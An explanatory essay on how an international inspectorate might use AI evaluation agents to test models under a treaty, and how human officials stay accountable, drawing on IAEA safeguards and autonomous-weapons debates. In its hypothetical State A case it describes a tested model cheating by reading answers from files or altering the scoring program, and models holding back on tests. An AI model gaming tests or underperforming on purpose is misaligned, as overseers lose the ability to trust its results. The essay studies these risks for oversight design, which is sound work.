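# Human inspectors and accountability when AI agents run model evaluations

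## How an automated inspection of an AI model would work

A model evaluation is a set of tests that measure what an AI model can or will do. Testers give the model a task, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and score the outcome. Each attempt at a task is called a run. A language model can respond differently each time it is given the same task, so testers usually make several runs per task and report the share that succeed. Developers evaluate their own models before release, largely to learn whether a model would help somebody build a weapon or break into computers.

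If states agreed by treaty to limit what they do with such models, they would need a way to check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives an example of a possible rule. Developers of future frontier models (the most capable of their time) would have to test how far each model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, they would have to reduce it, and show this with further tests, before deploying the model on a large scale. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse limits they cannot verify, because a state that obeys such a rule while its rival ignores it is at a disadvantage.

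The inspection would be carried out by an inspectorate, an international organisation that checks whether states keep a treaty's rules. No inspectorate exists for AI. The nearest equivalent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses both instruments and visiting inspectors to check on nuclear material.

Testing a rival's model is harder than testing one's own. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties: making sure the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data from the other. Inspectors could check that the code and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine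 how a model behaves) in the sealed area match those the state has deployed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of evaluation is young, so tests may miss many important properties of a model even on perfectly secure hardware.

A model evaluation also covers only part of what an inspectorate would want to know. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared activity, where a state reports its models and inspectors test whether the report is true, from searching for undeclared activity, such as a hidden data centre. Even a flawless test of a declared model provides no evidence about a secret one. To detect undeclared activity, states would depend on monitoring devices attached to AI chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

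### Scripts, people and agents

Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways of running the tests: hard-coded tests, human auditors and AI auditors.

A hard-coded test is a script that runs a model through a fixed list of tasks and applies a fixed scoring rule. Both states can read the whole script in advance, and either can rerun it and compare results. But a state that knows the script can train its model to do badly on exactly those tasks, and the script cannot investigate a strange result. For example, if a run fails because a software tool was missing, the script records a failure and continues to the next task.

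A human auditor would notice the missing tool. People can rephrase a question, try another route, and judge whether a model solved a problem or found a way around it. But they are slow, and few have the skill. Most importantly, they remember what they have seen, so an inspector who has spent weeks probing a state's most advanced model leaves knowing things about it that the state would rather keep secret.

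An AI auditor, or evaluation agent, is an AI system that chooses tests for another model, runs them and scores the results. Unlike a script, it picks its next step based on what the tested model has just done. If a run fails because a tool is missing, the agent can install the tool and repeat the run. If the model correctly answers a long problem almost at once, the agent can search the log for where the answer came from. Many copies can work at the same time, which makes it practical to do a number of runs that would take a human team months.

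The agent also appeals to states because it can protect their secrets. Its operators can wipe its memory after the work is over, so it could closely examine material that no state would show a foreign inspector and report only the result both sides had agreed to release. Scher and Thiergart write that "a mutually trusted AI system conducting model evaluations" could confirm complex facts about a model without revealing anything else, provided AI technology develops favourably.

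Wiping the agent's memory, however, means that nobody can question it later about a score. A human reviewer can learn only from the run record, the stored log of everything that the tested model and the agent did in a run. A full record contains the secrets that the wipe was meant to protect, but without enough detail a reviewer may not be able to tell an honest success from a trick. The inspectorate will therefore want to keep more of the record than the state does.

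Trust in the agent is another open problem. The companies best able to build it are in the countries with the most to inspect. The inspected state must believe that the agent will not leak anything, and every other state must believe that it will not inspect its maker's home country less strictly.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved. Until research advances a good deal, a determined state could probably get round both the security features inside AI chips and the devices attached to them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, but how well they would work is unclear. Even if an inspectorate proved beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit, states would still need a separate argument that the limit keeps people safe. The paper is best read as a careful but untried design. It draws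 on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not gone through formal peer review.

### The diplomatic position in November 2026

Governments have begun to discuss such a body but have not agreed to create one. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that 20 other leaders and ministers had joined. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators sufficient access. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. One reason it gives is that capable AI systems have recently got around test safeguards and broken into real systems,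 which is also a reason for caution about basing a treaty on test results.

Støre compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the proposal. The Call is not binding. It neither creates an agency nor sets the thresholds, and governments would have to negotiate those details, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Several of the states that matter most did not join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing on 22 September.

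France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a later text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 9 November, along with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and endorse independent third-party evaluation. But they leave oversight with national authorities, and the developers undertake to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA had complained that the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which also found it unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

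In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to compare practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Exchanging methods would be a much smaller step than letting a rival's inspectors, or their agents, test one's own models.

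Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump's objection would presumably apply to an inspectorate with authority over American models. The next day Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers launching military operations, but not judging whether another state has kept a treaty, and no commitment on that point has yet been written. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

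### From mandate to political decision

In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids states to deploy, without extra safeguards, any model that succeeds in more than 50% of runs on 100 agreed tasks. State A has deployed a model without those safeguards. The inspectorate's evaluation agents run the model 1,000 times, ten times per task, and report 560 successes, a rate of 56%. They flag 80 of the 560 as possible cheating, meaning that the model may have been marked successful without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a file or altering the scoring program.

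The inspection begins with a mandate in which the member states specify what the inspectorate may examine, what access it gets and what counts as a breach. The mandate sets the 50% line, and the inspectorate has no power to change it. Somebody then has to turn the mandate into tests by deciding which tools the model may use, how long it may work, what counts as a success, and what sort of behaviour an agent should flag. If the mandate doesn't cover cheating, the test designers decide what to flag, and State A may well dispute their decision afterwards.

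Next the agents make their runs, and software flags runs that appear irregular before anyone has reviewed them. A person then reads the run record and tries to explain what happened. Some flags will have an ordinary explanation, such as a task that allowed a shortcut its designers had overlooked. An irregularity that the reviewer cannot yet explain is called an anomaly. Reviewers also have reason to sample the 480 successes and 440 failures without a flag, because an agent may have overlooked a trick or failed to notice a model holding back.

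The inspectorate then draws up a finding, its formal statement of what it has established about a state. To move from a test result, such as "The agents recorded 560 successes in 1,000 runs", to a finding, such as "State A deployed a model above the limit without the required safeguards", somebody must decide whether flagged runs count as successes, count as failures or are left out. A named official then signs off on the finding and becomes answerable for it. From then on, State A can address its objections to that official and their office.

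What happens to State A is a political decision for the member states. They might order a second inspection, demand that State A withdraw the model, impose sanctions or do nothing. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. If a treaty let an agent's score trigger a penalty automatically, nobody could stop a mistake before it led to a penalty.

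State A could also refuse to let the agents in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty might treat refusal as a breach of procedure, or let others presume from it that the state has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Either way, the inspectorate could report against State A even with no test scores.

### False accusation and missed violation

An inspectorate can find a violation by a state that complied (a false accusation) or find compliance by a state that broke the rules (a missed violation). Suppose State A's model cheated in all 80 flagged runs and cannot do those tasks without cheating. An inspectorate that reported a rate of 56% would then falsely accuse State A. If instead the agents raised the flags in error and the model did the work, an inspectorate that scored the 80 runs as failures would clear a state that had broken the treaty.

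More testing would not resolve the doubt about the flagged runs. With 1,000 independent runs, the 56% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so chance is a poor explanation for a result above the line. The flagged runs account for eight points of the 56%. Running 10,000 tests would shrink the margin to about one point, but if the agents kept flagging runs at the same rate, there would be 800 successes in doubt for the same reason.

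False accusations are more likely to come to light than missed violations. State A knows its own model better than any inspector does, and if the inspectorate accuses it falsely, it has every reason to protest and produce evidence. If the inspectorate misses a violation, only State A knows for certain, and it has good reason to keep quiet. Other states have to wait for a whistleblower, an intelligence report or an accident, and Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. An inspectorate that judged its methods by the complaints it received would hear mostly about its false accusations, and would be tempted to score doubtful runs in the accused state's favour.

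A false accusation could force State A to withdraw a lawful model or disclose secrets to defend itself, and it would give other governments a reason to distrust the next finding. A missed violation would leave a dangerous model in use and put the states that complied at a disadvantage. Which error the inspectorate risks in State A's case depends on what happened in 80 runs that only software has examined so far.

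## What the IAEA leaves to instruments and what it keeps for people

The IAEA already lets software sort evidence before an inspector looks at it, so its practice is the nearest working model for an inspectorate that relies on evaluation agents. A state with a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and the Agency verifies that the state has not diverted any of it to weapons. Equipment does part of this work between inspectors' visits.

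### Equipment that stays on the site

Cameras monitor places such as the ponds where power stations keep used fuel, which contains plutonium. They run continuously so that inspectors can verify that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*.

An inspector fixes a seal to a container or a piece of equipment, and a broken seal is evidence that somebody may have opened it. The Agency is replacing its older passive seals, which often had to go back to headquarters for checking, with a type that an inspector can check on the spot. In some storage facilities, a laser curtain monitors a whole area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

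Other unattended devices measure radiation. One, supplied by the United States, measures the enrichment and the mass of U-235 in the uranium cylinders that enter and leave an enrichment plant, where operators raise the share of that isotope.

Some facilities send their data straight to the Agency's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. This remote data transmission saves inspectors a trip to collect the data and gives early warning when a device begins to fail. According to an undated Agency handout published by the American Nuclear Society, the Agency monitored 137 facilities remotely, about a tenth of the places then under safeguards.

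In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Agency figures reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Xinhua's list does not include inspectors' time, but the IAEA counted 14,302 days in the field across 3,136 verifications in 2023. In 2022 it counted 14,066 days, with 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*. That is an average of about ten days per location, but the Agency concentrates on the most sensitive sites, so inspectors visit many locations far less often than that.

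The Agency uses the equipment to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Suppose an inspector measures the fuel in a cask, then closes and seals the cask in view of a camera. A year later, if the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, a colleague can rely on the first measurement without opening the cask. If somebody has broken the seal or switched off the camera, the colleague can't be sure the contents are the same and may have to measure them again. North Korea expelled the Agency's inspectors in 2009, and knowledge of its weapons programme now rests on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*.

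Equipment can also stand in for inspectors who cannot reach a site, as it has in Ukraine during the war. The Agency's cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors were available in more than 99.9% of uses in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its Director General's yearly report to the member states. The figure is one minus the ratio of system failures to total uses, so a camera counts as available if it recorded properly, even if the reviewer then overlooked something in the footage.

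### From one camera to a conclusion about a state

People choose which instruments the Agency uses in each state. A state evaluation group, made up of staff from the safeguards department, works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. A route that would take two years or less generally gets more frequent and intensive checks than one that would take five. The group then chooses the measures, such as cameras, seals and visits, and how often to use them. Several levels of management and a departmental committee review the plan, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it.

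A camera above a fuel pond at a Canadian power station records continuously, and the footage is transmitted to an IAEA office or brought there by an inspector. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software, which learns from example images what to look for, to help review footage from seven facilities in Canada, and has validated it for one in Japan. An inspector still does the review, but the software picks out moments that may matter, such as the movement of a cask, which saves inspectors much of the time they used to spend on footage in which nothing happens.

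Suppose the inspector sees footage of a cask leaving the pond on a day when the operator had declared no transfer. The footage shows when the cask moved, but not whether the operator moved an empty cask for maintenance, reported the wrong date or took fuel away. To find out, the inspector would compare the footage with the declaration, question the operator and perhaps count the fuel.

The state evaluation group then compares the result with the state's own accounts, the seal checks, laboratory results from samples, satellite images, trade data and public sources, looking for inconsistencies. The group presumably also drafts the state evaluation report that follows. The Director General's report does not say who drafts it, but describes the group as the staff with the expertise to evaluate all the information about a state. Committees from several departments regularly review these reports,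 and each year the Deputy Director General appoints teams to repeat the review for a selection of states. The reviewers can catch a colleague's mistake, but all these checks take place inside the Agency.

The IAEA drew conclusions for 2025 about 179 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements in force, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report from El Balad. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 63, it concluded this only of the declared material, because its staff were still assessing whether those states had undeclared material or activities. It drew no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, whose agreements include an outdated protocol that suspends the Agency's right to carry out verification there.

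An AI inspectorate could use the same range. If its staff could not settle whether State A's 80 flagged runs were genuine successes, they could decline to draw a conclusion rather than choose between a false accusation and a missed violation. A state might exploit that option by withholding access, so the inspectorate would need to explain publicly why it had reached no conclusion. The Agency did this in advance in its dispute with Iran, warning in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026).

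The Director General heads the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, and answers for what it reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Secretariat gave its conclusions for 2024 in a yearly report. In June 2025 the Board took note of the report and authorised the release of a public statement based on it. By taking note, the governors received the staff's conclusions without adopting each one.

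The Board has a larger role when the staff suspect a breach. Under the Agency's statute, the Director General passes inspectors' reports of non-compliance to the Board. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply and, if it has, reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board can also adopt its own resolutions, as it did on Iran on 10 June 2026 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). A camera's evidence therefore passes through an inspector, an evaluation group, reviewers, the Director General and a meeting of governments before any penalty.

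### The European Commission's review tool

Software has gone furthest into this chain in the review of footage. The European Union has its own nuclear inspectors, under the Euratom treaty, who work alongside the Agency's. In a video review room in Luxembourg, they go through thousands of hours of footage from installations across the EU. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?*, published on 19 May 2026 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes an AI tool for this work.

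Inspectors train the tool to identify periods when something relevant may have happened. In the Centre's example, six months of footage contained 700 events that an inspector would once have reviewed by hand, and the tool reduced these to 11. The models learn quickly from limited data and are then tested at length with the inspectors, who keep control over the outcome of the review. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU. The Agency plans to add a similar Commission tool to its own review software, where the tool's object detection would complement the Agency's.

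The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no rate of missed events and reports no independent test. It also does not say whether anyone reviewed the 689 events the tool set aside, or whether the example is typical of other installations. An inspector who reviews the remaining 11 will soon recognise a false alarm, but will not see any relevant event among the 689.

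Even a perfect result on that footage would be weak evidence. If all 11 events were relevant and a full manual check found no others, a tool that misses one relevant event in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. To be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of relevant events, testers would need to see it catch about 300 without a miss. At 22 a year, one installation would take more than 13 years to supply that many, so testers would have to combine footage from many sites or stage events. They would need staged events in any case, because routine footage would contain few examples of an operator trying to hide a diversion from the camera.

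The Centre also publishes no miss rate for human reviewers, who may overlook the one clip that matters after watching hundreds of uneventful ones. The tool may well be more reliable than the manual review it replaces. To find out, testers would have to give inspectors and the software the same footage, with staged events in it, and count what each missed.

### What the 2025 workshop would keep for people

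In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI in its work. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarizes their discussions. According to the summary, AI already helps review footage and rank information from public sources, but it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The summary also calls for people to keep control of safeguards processes and the resulting findings and conclusions.

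The workshop's position is stricter than a rule that a person must make the final decision. Such a rule would let software draft a conclusion about State A for an official to accept or reject. The workshop's position excludes the draft too. Software could show an analyst footage or documents, but the analyst would have to reach a view without a proposed answer.

It is less clear whether "cannot" describes the limits of the technology or lays down a rule. Much of the summary is about technical limits. AI models invent plausible falsehoods, confuse correlation with causation and reach decisions that people cannot always explain. Those judgments date from early 2025, and better systems may overcome some of the limits. An inspectorate that kept conclusions for people only because machines were unreliable would have to reconsider whenever the machines improved. A firmer reason would be that an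 accused state is entitled to an official who can explain the conclusion and answer for it. The summary recommends transparency and accountability as ways to maintain trust, which points toward this reason, but it does not develop the argument.

The summary is not Agency policy either. The safeguards department edited it, but under the summary's disclaimer the named authors or participants remain responsible for the views. The department's directors expect it to inform their internal guidelines on AI. The Agency's member states have not adopted it, so an inspectorate for AI could cite it as expert opinion but not as an established rule of nuclear inspection.

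### Where an evaluation agent differs from a camera

A camera records whatever happens in front of it, but an evaluation agent helps determine what happens by choosing the tests. If the Agency's software overlooks a cask, the footage still exists, and a second inspector or a different program can review it. If an agent never tries the approach that would have got State A's model to succeed, a reviewer could read the entire run record without learning that the approach would have worked. To find out, the inspectorate would have to run new tests, and by then State A might have changed the model or withdrawn access.

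The agent also interprets more than review software does. The software picks out a clip, and an inspector works out what it means. An agent that records a success in State A's case has already judged that the model did the task, and one that flags the run as possible cheating has also proposed an explanation of how the model got its answer. The person who reviews the run starts from the agent's account, and may find it harder to form an independent one than an inspector who starts from a picture of a cask.

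Continuity of knowledge also works differently for software. A fuel assembly is in only one place at a time, so a seal on its cask gives inspectors some evidence of where the material is. State A could let the inspectorate seal a server that holds its model and still run a copy of the weights elsewhere, or train that copy further after the test. A check that the tested weights match the deployed ones, of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose, would be valid only for the copies it covered and at the time it was done. The inspectorate would need to repeat the check or monitor the computers that run the model.

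Some of the Agency's work comes closer to what an evaluation agent would do. Software automatically collects items from public sources, and an analyst then validates each item and assesses whether it is relevant. If the software fails to collect an item, the analyst may never see it, much as a reviewer never sees a test that an agent did not run. The Agency also has a partly autonomous robot that moves across the surface of a storage pond and verifies used fuel by looking for the glow the fuel gives off under water. That glow is a known physical sign, but an evaluation agent may have to decide for itself what counts as a sign that a model is cheating or holding back.

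An AI inspectorate could still copy the way the Agency plans its checks. Staff could write a testing plan for each state, a committee could review it, and a senior official could approve it before any agent began work. The plan could fix the tasks, the number of runs and the permitted tools, but not every choice an agent makes during a run, such as whether to install a missing tool, rephrase an instruction or give up. If the plan left those choices to the agent, staff would see them only afterwards, in whatever part of the run record State A had allowed the inspectorate to keep.

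## Judging whether human control is real: the standard from autonomous weapons

In State A's case, the agents make thousands of small choices before an inspector opens the run record. An official could then sign the report without having had any real influence on it. Governments and campaigners have argued over the same problem in autonomous weapons since 2013. Their debate produced the standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to have real rather than nominal control over a machine's consequential acts.

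An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody activates it. The person who launches it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose remote pilot decides on every shot is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### From a campaign phrase to a UN draft

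In 2013 the British government said its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, replied that this promise meant little until ministers explained what they meant by control. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. They also argued that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's signal, without being clearly aware of the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. An official who signs a report because an agent has marked it complete is in much the same position.

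The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and later set up a group of governmental experts, which has worked since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft the chair revises as positions shift.

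The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to secure it. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a human should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and somebody should be able to switch it off in time. The draft also covers training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

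The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after late cuts. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report still makes human control and judgment a condition of complying with the law, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that testing, predictability and reliability were essential to making control meaningful. An inspectorate that copied the September wording would leave out the properties a reviewer most needs in an evaluation agent, since nobody can check a score without tracing how the agent arrived at it.

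The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described opposition from the United States and Russia. The ICRC regretted the result and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. The talks have so far produced arguments that an inspectorate could use, but no binding rule.

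### The rival wording

American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise such judgment over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the moment of use than a munition that circles over a city in search of a target.

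The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the American case that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose opponents ignore it, and that commanders, operators and designers stay accountable either way. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states favoured a binding standard of human control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

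In September the chair proposed a compromise that changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan supporting the change. Israel's delegate thought the older order encouraged people to read the phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon. Norway, Pakistan and China preferred the older order. Pakistan's delegate argued that if "human" modifies only "judgment", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. The final report used the new order. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

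The word order would matter to an inspectorate that used one agent to check another's scores. On a loose reading of "control and human judgment", the second agent's check would count as control, and a person would only have to make some judgment at the end. The older order would require people to exercise the control as well.

Pakistan also objected to a clause under which people exercise control "provided they determine" that an attack will be lawful. A state could satisfy the rule by making that determination in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Sign-off carries the same danger, because an official certifies that the report is sound and everyone else then treats the certificate as the check.

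### Two conditions for control

The diplomats have argued about wording without agreeing on what control is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an account based on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons and they can own them as theirs.

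The condition called tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. It does not require anyone to watch the system continuously. Suppose State A's model alters the scoring program so that it prints "pass", and the agent records a success. The member states wanted to know whether the model could do the task, but the agent responded to the printed result instead. Tracking has failed, even if an official watched every step on a screen.

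The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows the agents well but treats the signature as a formality meets only half of this condition. So does a diplomat who is ready to take the blame but cannot explain how an agent decides that a run succeeded.

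Applying tracking to an inspection requires deciding whose reasons count. Baker and colleagues' example of a treaty rule suggests an answer, since the rule's purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The agents should then respond to the reasons the member states wrote into the mandate, not to the preferences of State A or of the company that built the agents.

### The responsibility gap

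Tracing is also meant to address the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. The gap opens when a machine learns from experience and nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow's premise is that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for that responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared. The programmers gave fair warning that the weapon might choose badly, and they could not foresee this particular choice. The commander ordered its use but did not pick the target. The machine picked the target, but punishing it would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly take the blame, so using such weapons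 is wrong.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of the post. An inspectorate's sign-off similarly guarantees that somebody will answer for the finding, but not that this person had any influence over it, so the organisation may have appointed a scapegoat. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots puts control first for this reason. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control.

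Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared weapons with other engineered products. Regulators decide how often a bridge or a drug may fail. If the product stays within that tolerance, nobody may be to blame for a death. If it exceeds the tolerance, the blame falls on whoever built, approved or used it badly. On this view, an inspectorate would have to measure how often its agents misjudge a run and publish the error rate it is willing to accept. State A would then know the risk of a false accusation beforehand, but that would be little comfort if State A were wrongly accused.

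Both replies narrow Sparrow's gap without showing that a particular official had control in a particular case. (Whether the organisation owes State A a remedy is a separate matter of law.)

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor could be an internal auditor, an appeals panel or a lawyer for the accused state. The weapons debate suggests five questions about the official who approved a finding:

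- Did the official have the information, including the evidence against the conclusion?
- Was there time to examine it before signing?
- Did the official have the competence to spot a mistake by the agents, and know which mistakes they tend to make?
- Did the official have the authority to refuse, to send the report back or to order more tests?
- Has the official ever refused, and what happened then?

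Roff and Moyes asked for accurate information and time to act on it. The rolling text covers competence, since states would train people in what a weapon can and cannot do. Authority is close to what Pakistan's delegate called capacity, the ability to act, which he distinguished from care, a standard of conduct. An official could study a report with great care and still be unable to change anything in it.

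The question about past refusals is a check on the other answers, because an inspectorate can write information, time and authority into its procedures without anyone using them. But an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence when there have been few cases. If one draft report in 20 contained a serious error and the official caught every one, there would still be about a 36% chance of no refusals in the first 20 reports. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 60 reports, which an inspectorate might need many years to produce.

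### Ten minutes on State A's report

Suppose the official responsible opens the report on State A and approves it ten minutes later. That allows seven and a half seconds for each of the 80 flagged runs. During the first phase of the war in Gaza, Israeli operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Mako and Al-Thani write that these operators often served as little more than a rubber stamp. Israel's military has disputed such accounts, saying that Lavender was a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

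Ten minutes might still be enough if human reviewers had spent two weeks reading the flagged runs, and the official had followed their work and questioned them. The approval would then be the last step of a long human process, and an assessor would put the same five questions to the reviewers. If only software had read the runs, the official's ten minutes would be all the human judgment in the case. Experiments have also found that people who review machine output tend to defer to it.

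The information in the report matters as much as the time. State A's rate is 56% if the flagged runs count as successes, about 52% if the inspectorate leaves them out, and 48% if they count as failures. An official who saw only the first figure could not know that the accusation depends on how the flagged runs are scored. The assessor could test the official's competence by picking one flagged run and asking the official to explain, without help, why it counted. The official may also have formal authority to refuse but be unable to use it in practice, for instance because the Director has already told governments what the report will conclude.

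If nobody read the runs and the report gave a single figure, the approval would fail on information and time, whatever the answers to the other questions. State A would know from the signature whom to blame, but the signature would not be evidence that a person had judged the case.

### Where the weapons template fits badly

Delegates who resist strict human control over weapons often appeal to speed. Singapore's delegate said in September that an air-defence crew may have only seconds, which is too little time to intervene meaningfully, and Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return. An inspectorate can rarely make either argument. A finding takes weeks to prepare, the official can delay signing it, and the inspectorate can withdraw it before governments act on it. The inspectorate can therefore require more of its officials than an army requires of a gun crew, such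 as rerunning doubtful tests and hearing State A's explanation before signing. Withdrawal is less useful once the accusation is public, because other governments may go on believing it.

Refusal also has different consequences in the two cases. A soldier in doubt can usually hold fire, and the law of war favours doing so, but an official who refuses to sign may be letting a violation pass. So an assessor should not take a high number of refusals as proof of good judgment, and the official needs options besides yes and no, including the IAEA's option of drawing no conclusion.

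A more serious difficulty is that an evaluation agent's influence is spread over many choices that look trivial, whereas a weapon's most consequential choice is the strike. If an agent made 50 choices in each of State A's 1,000 runs, the rate the official sees would depend on 50,000 choices. No single choice would matter much, but a slight tendency to give up early could lower the rate by several points without producing any event for a reviewer to examine.

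At the weapons talks, the ICRC's delegate argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. By analogy, no person would have to approve each of the 50,000 choices, but people would have to limit how far those choices could change the result. Norway's delegate wanted to cap the number of attacks a weapon may make before somebody reauthorises it. An inspectorate could have its agents stop after every 100 runs until a person had read a sample, and could bar the agents from changing the time limit or the scoring rule.

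### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

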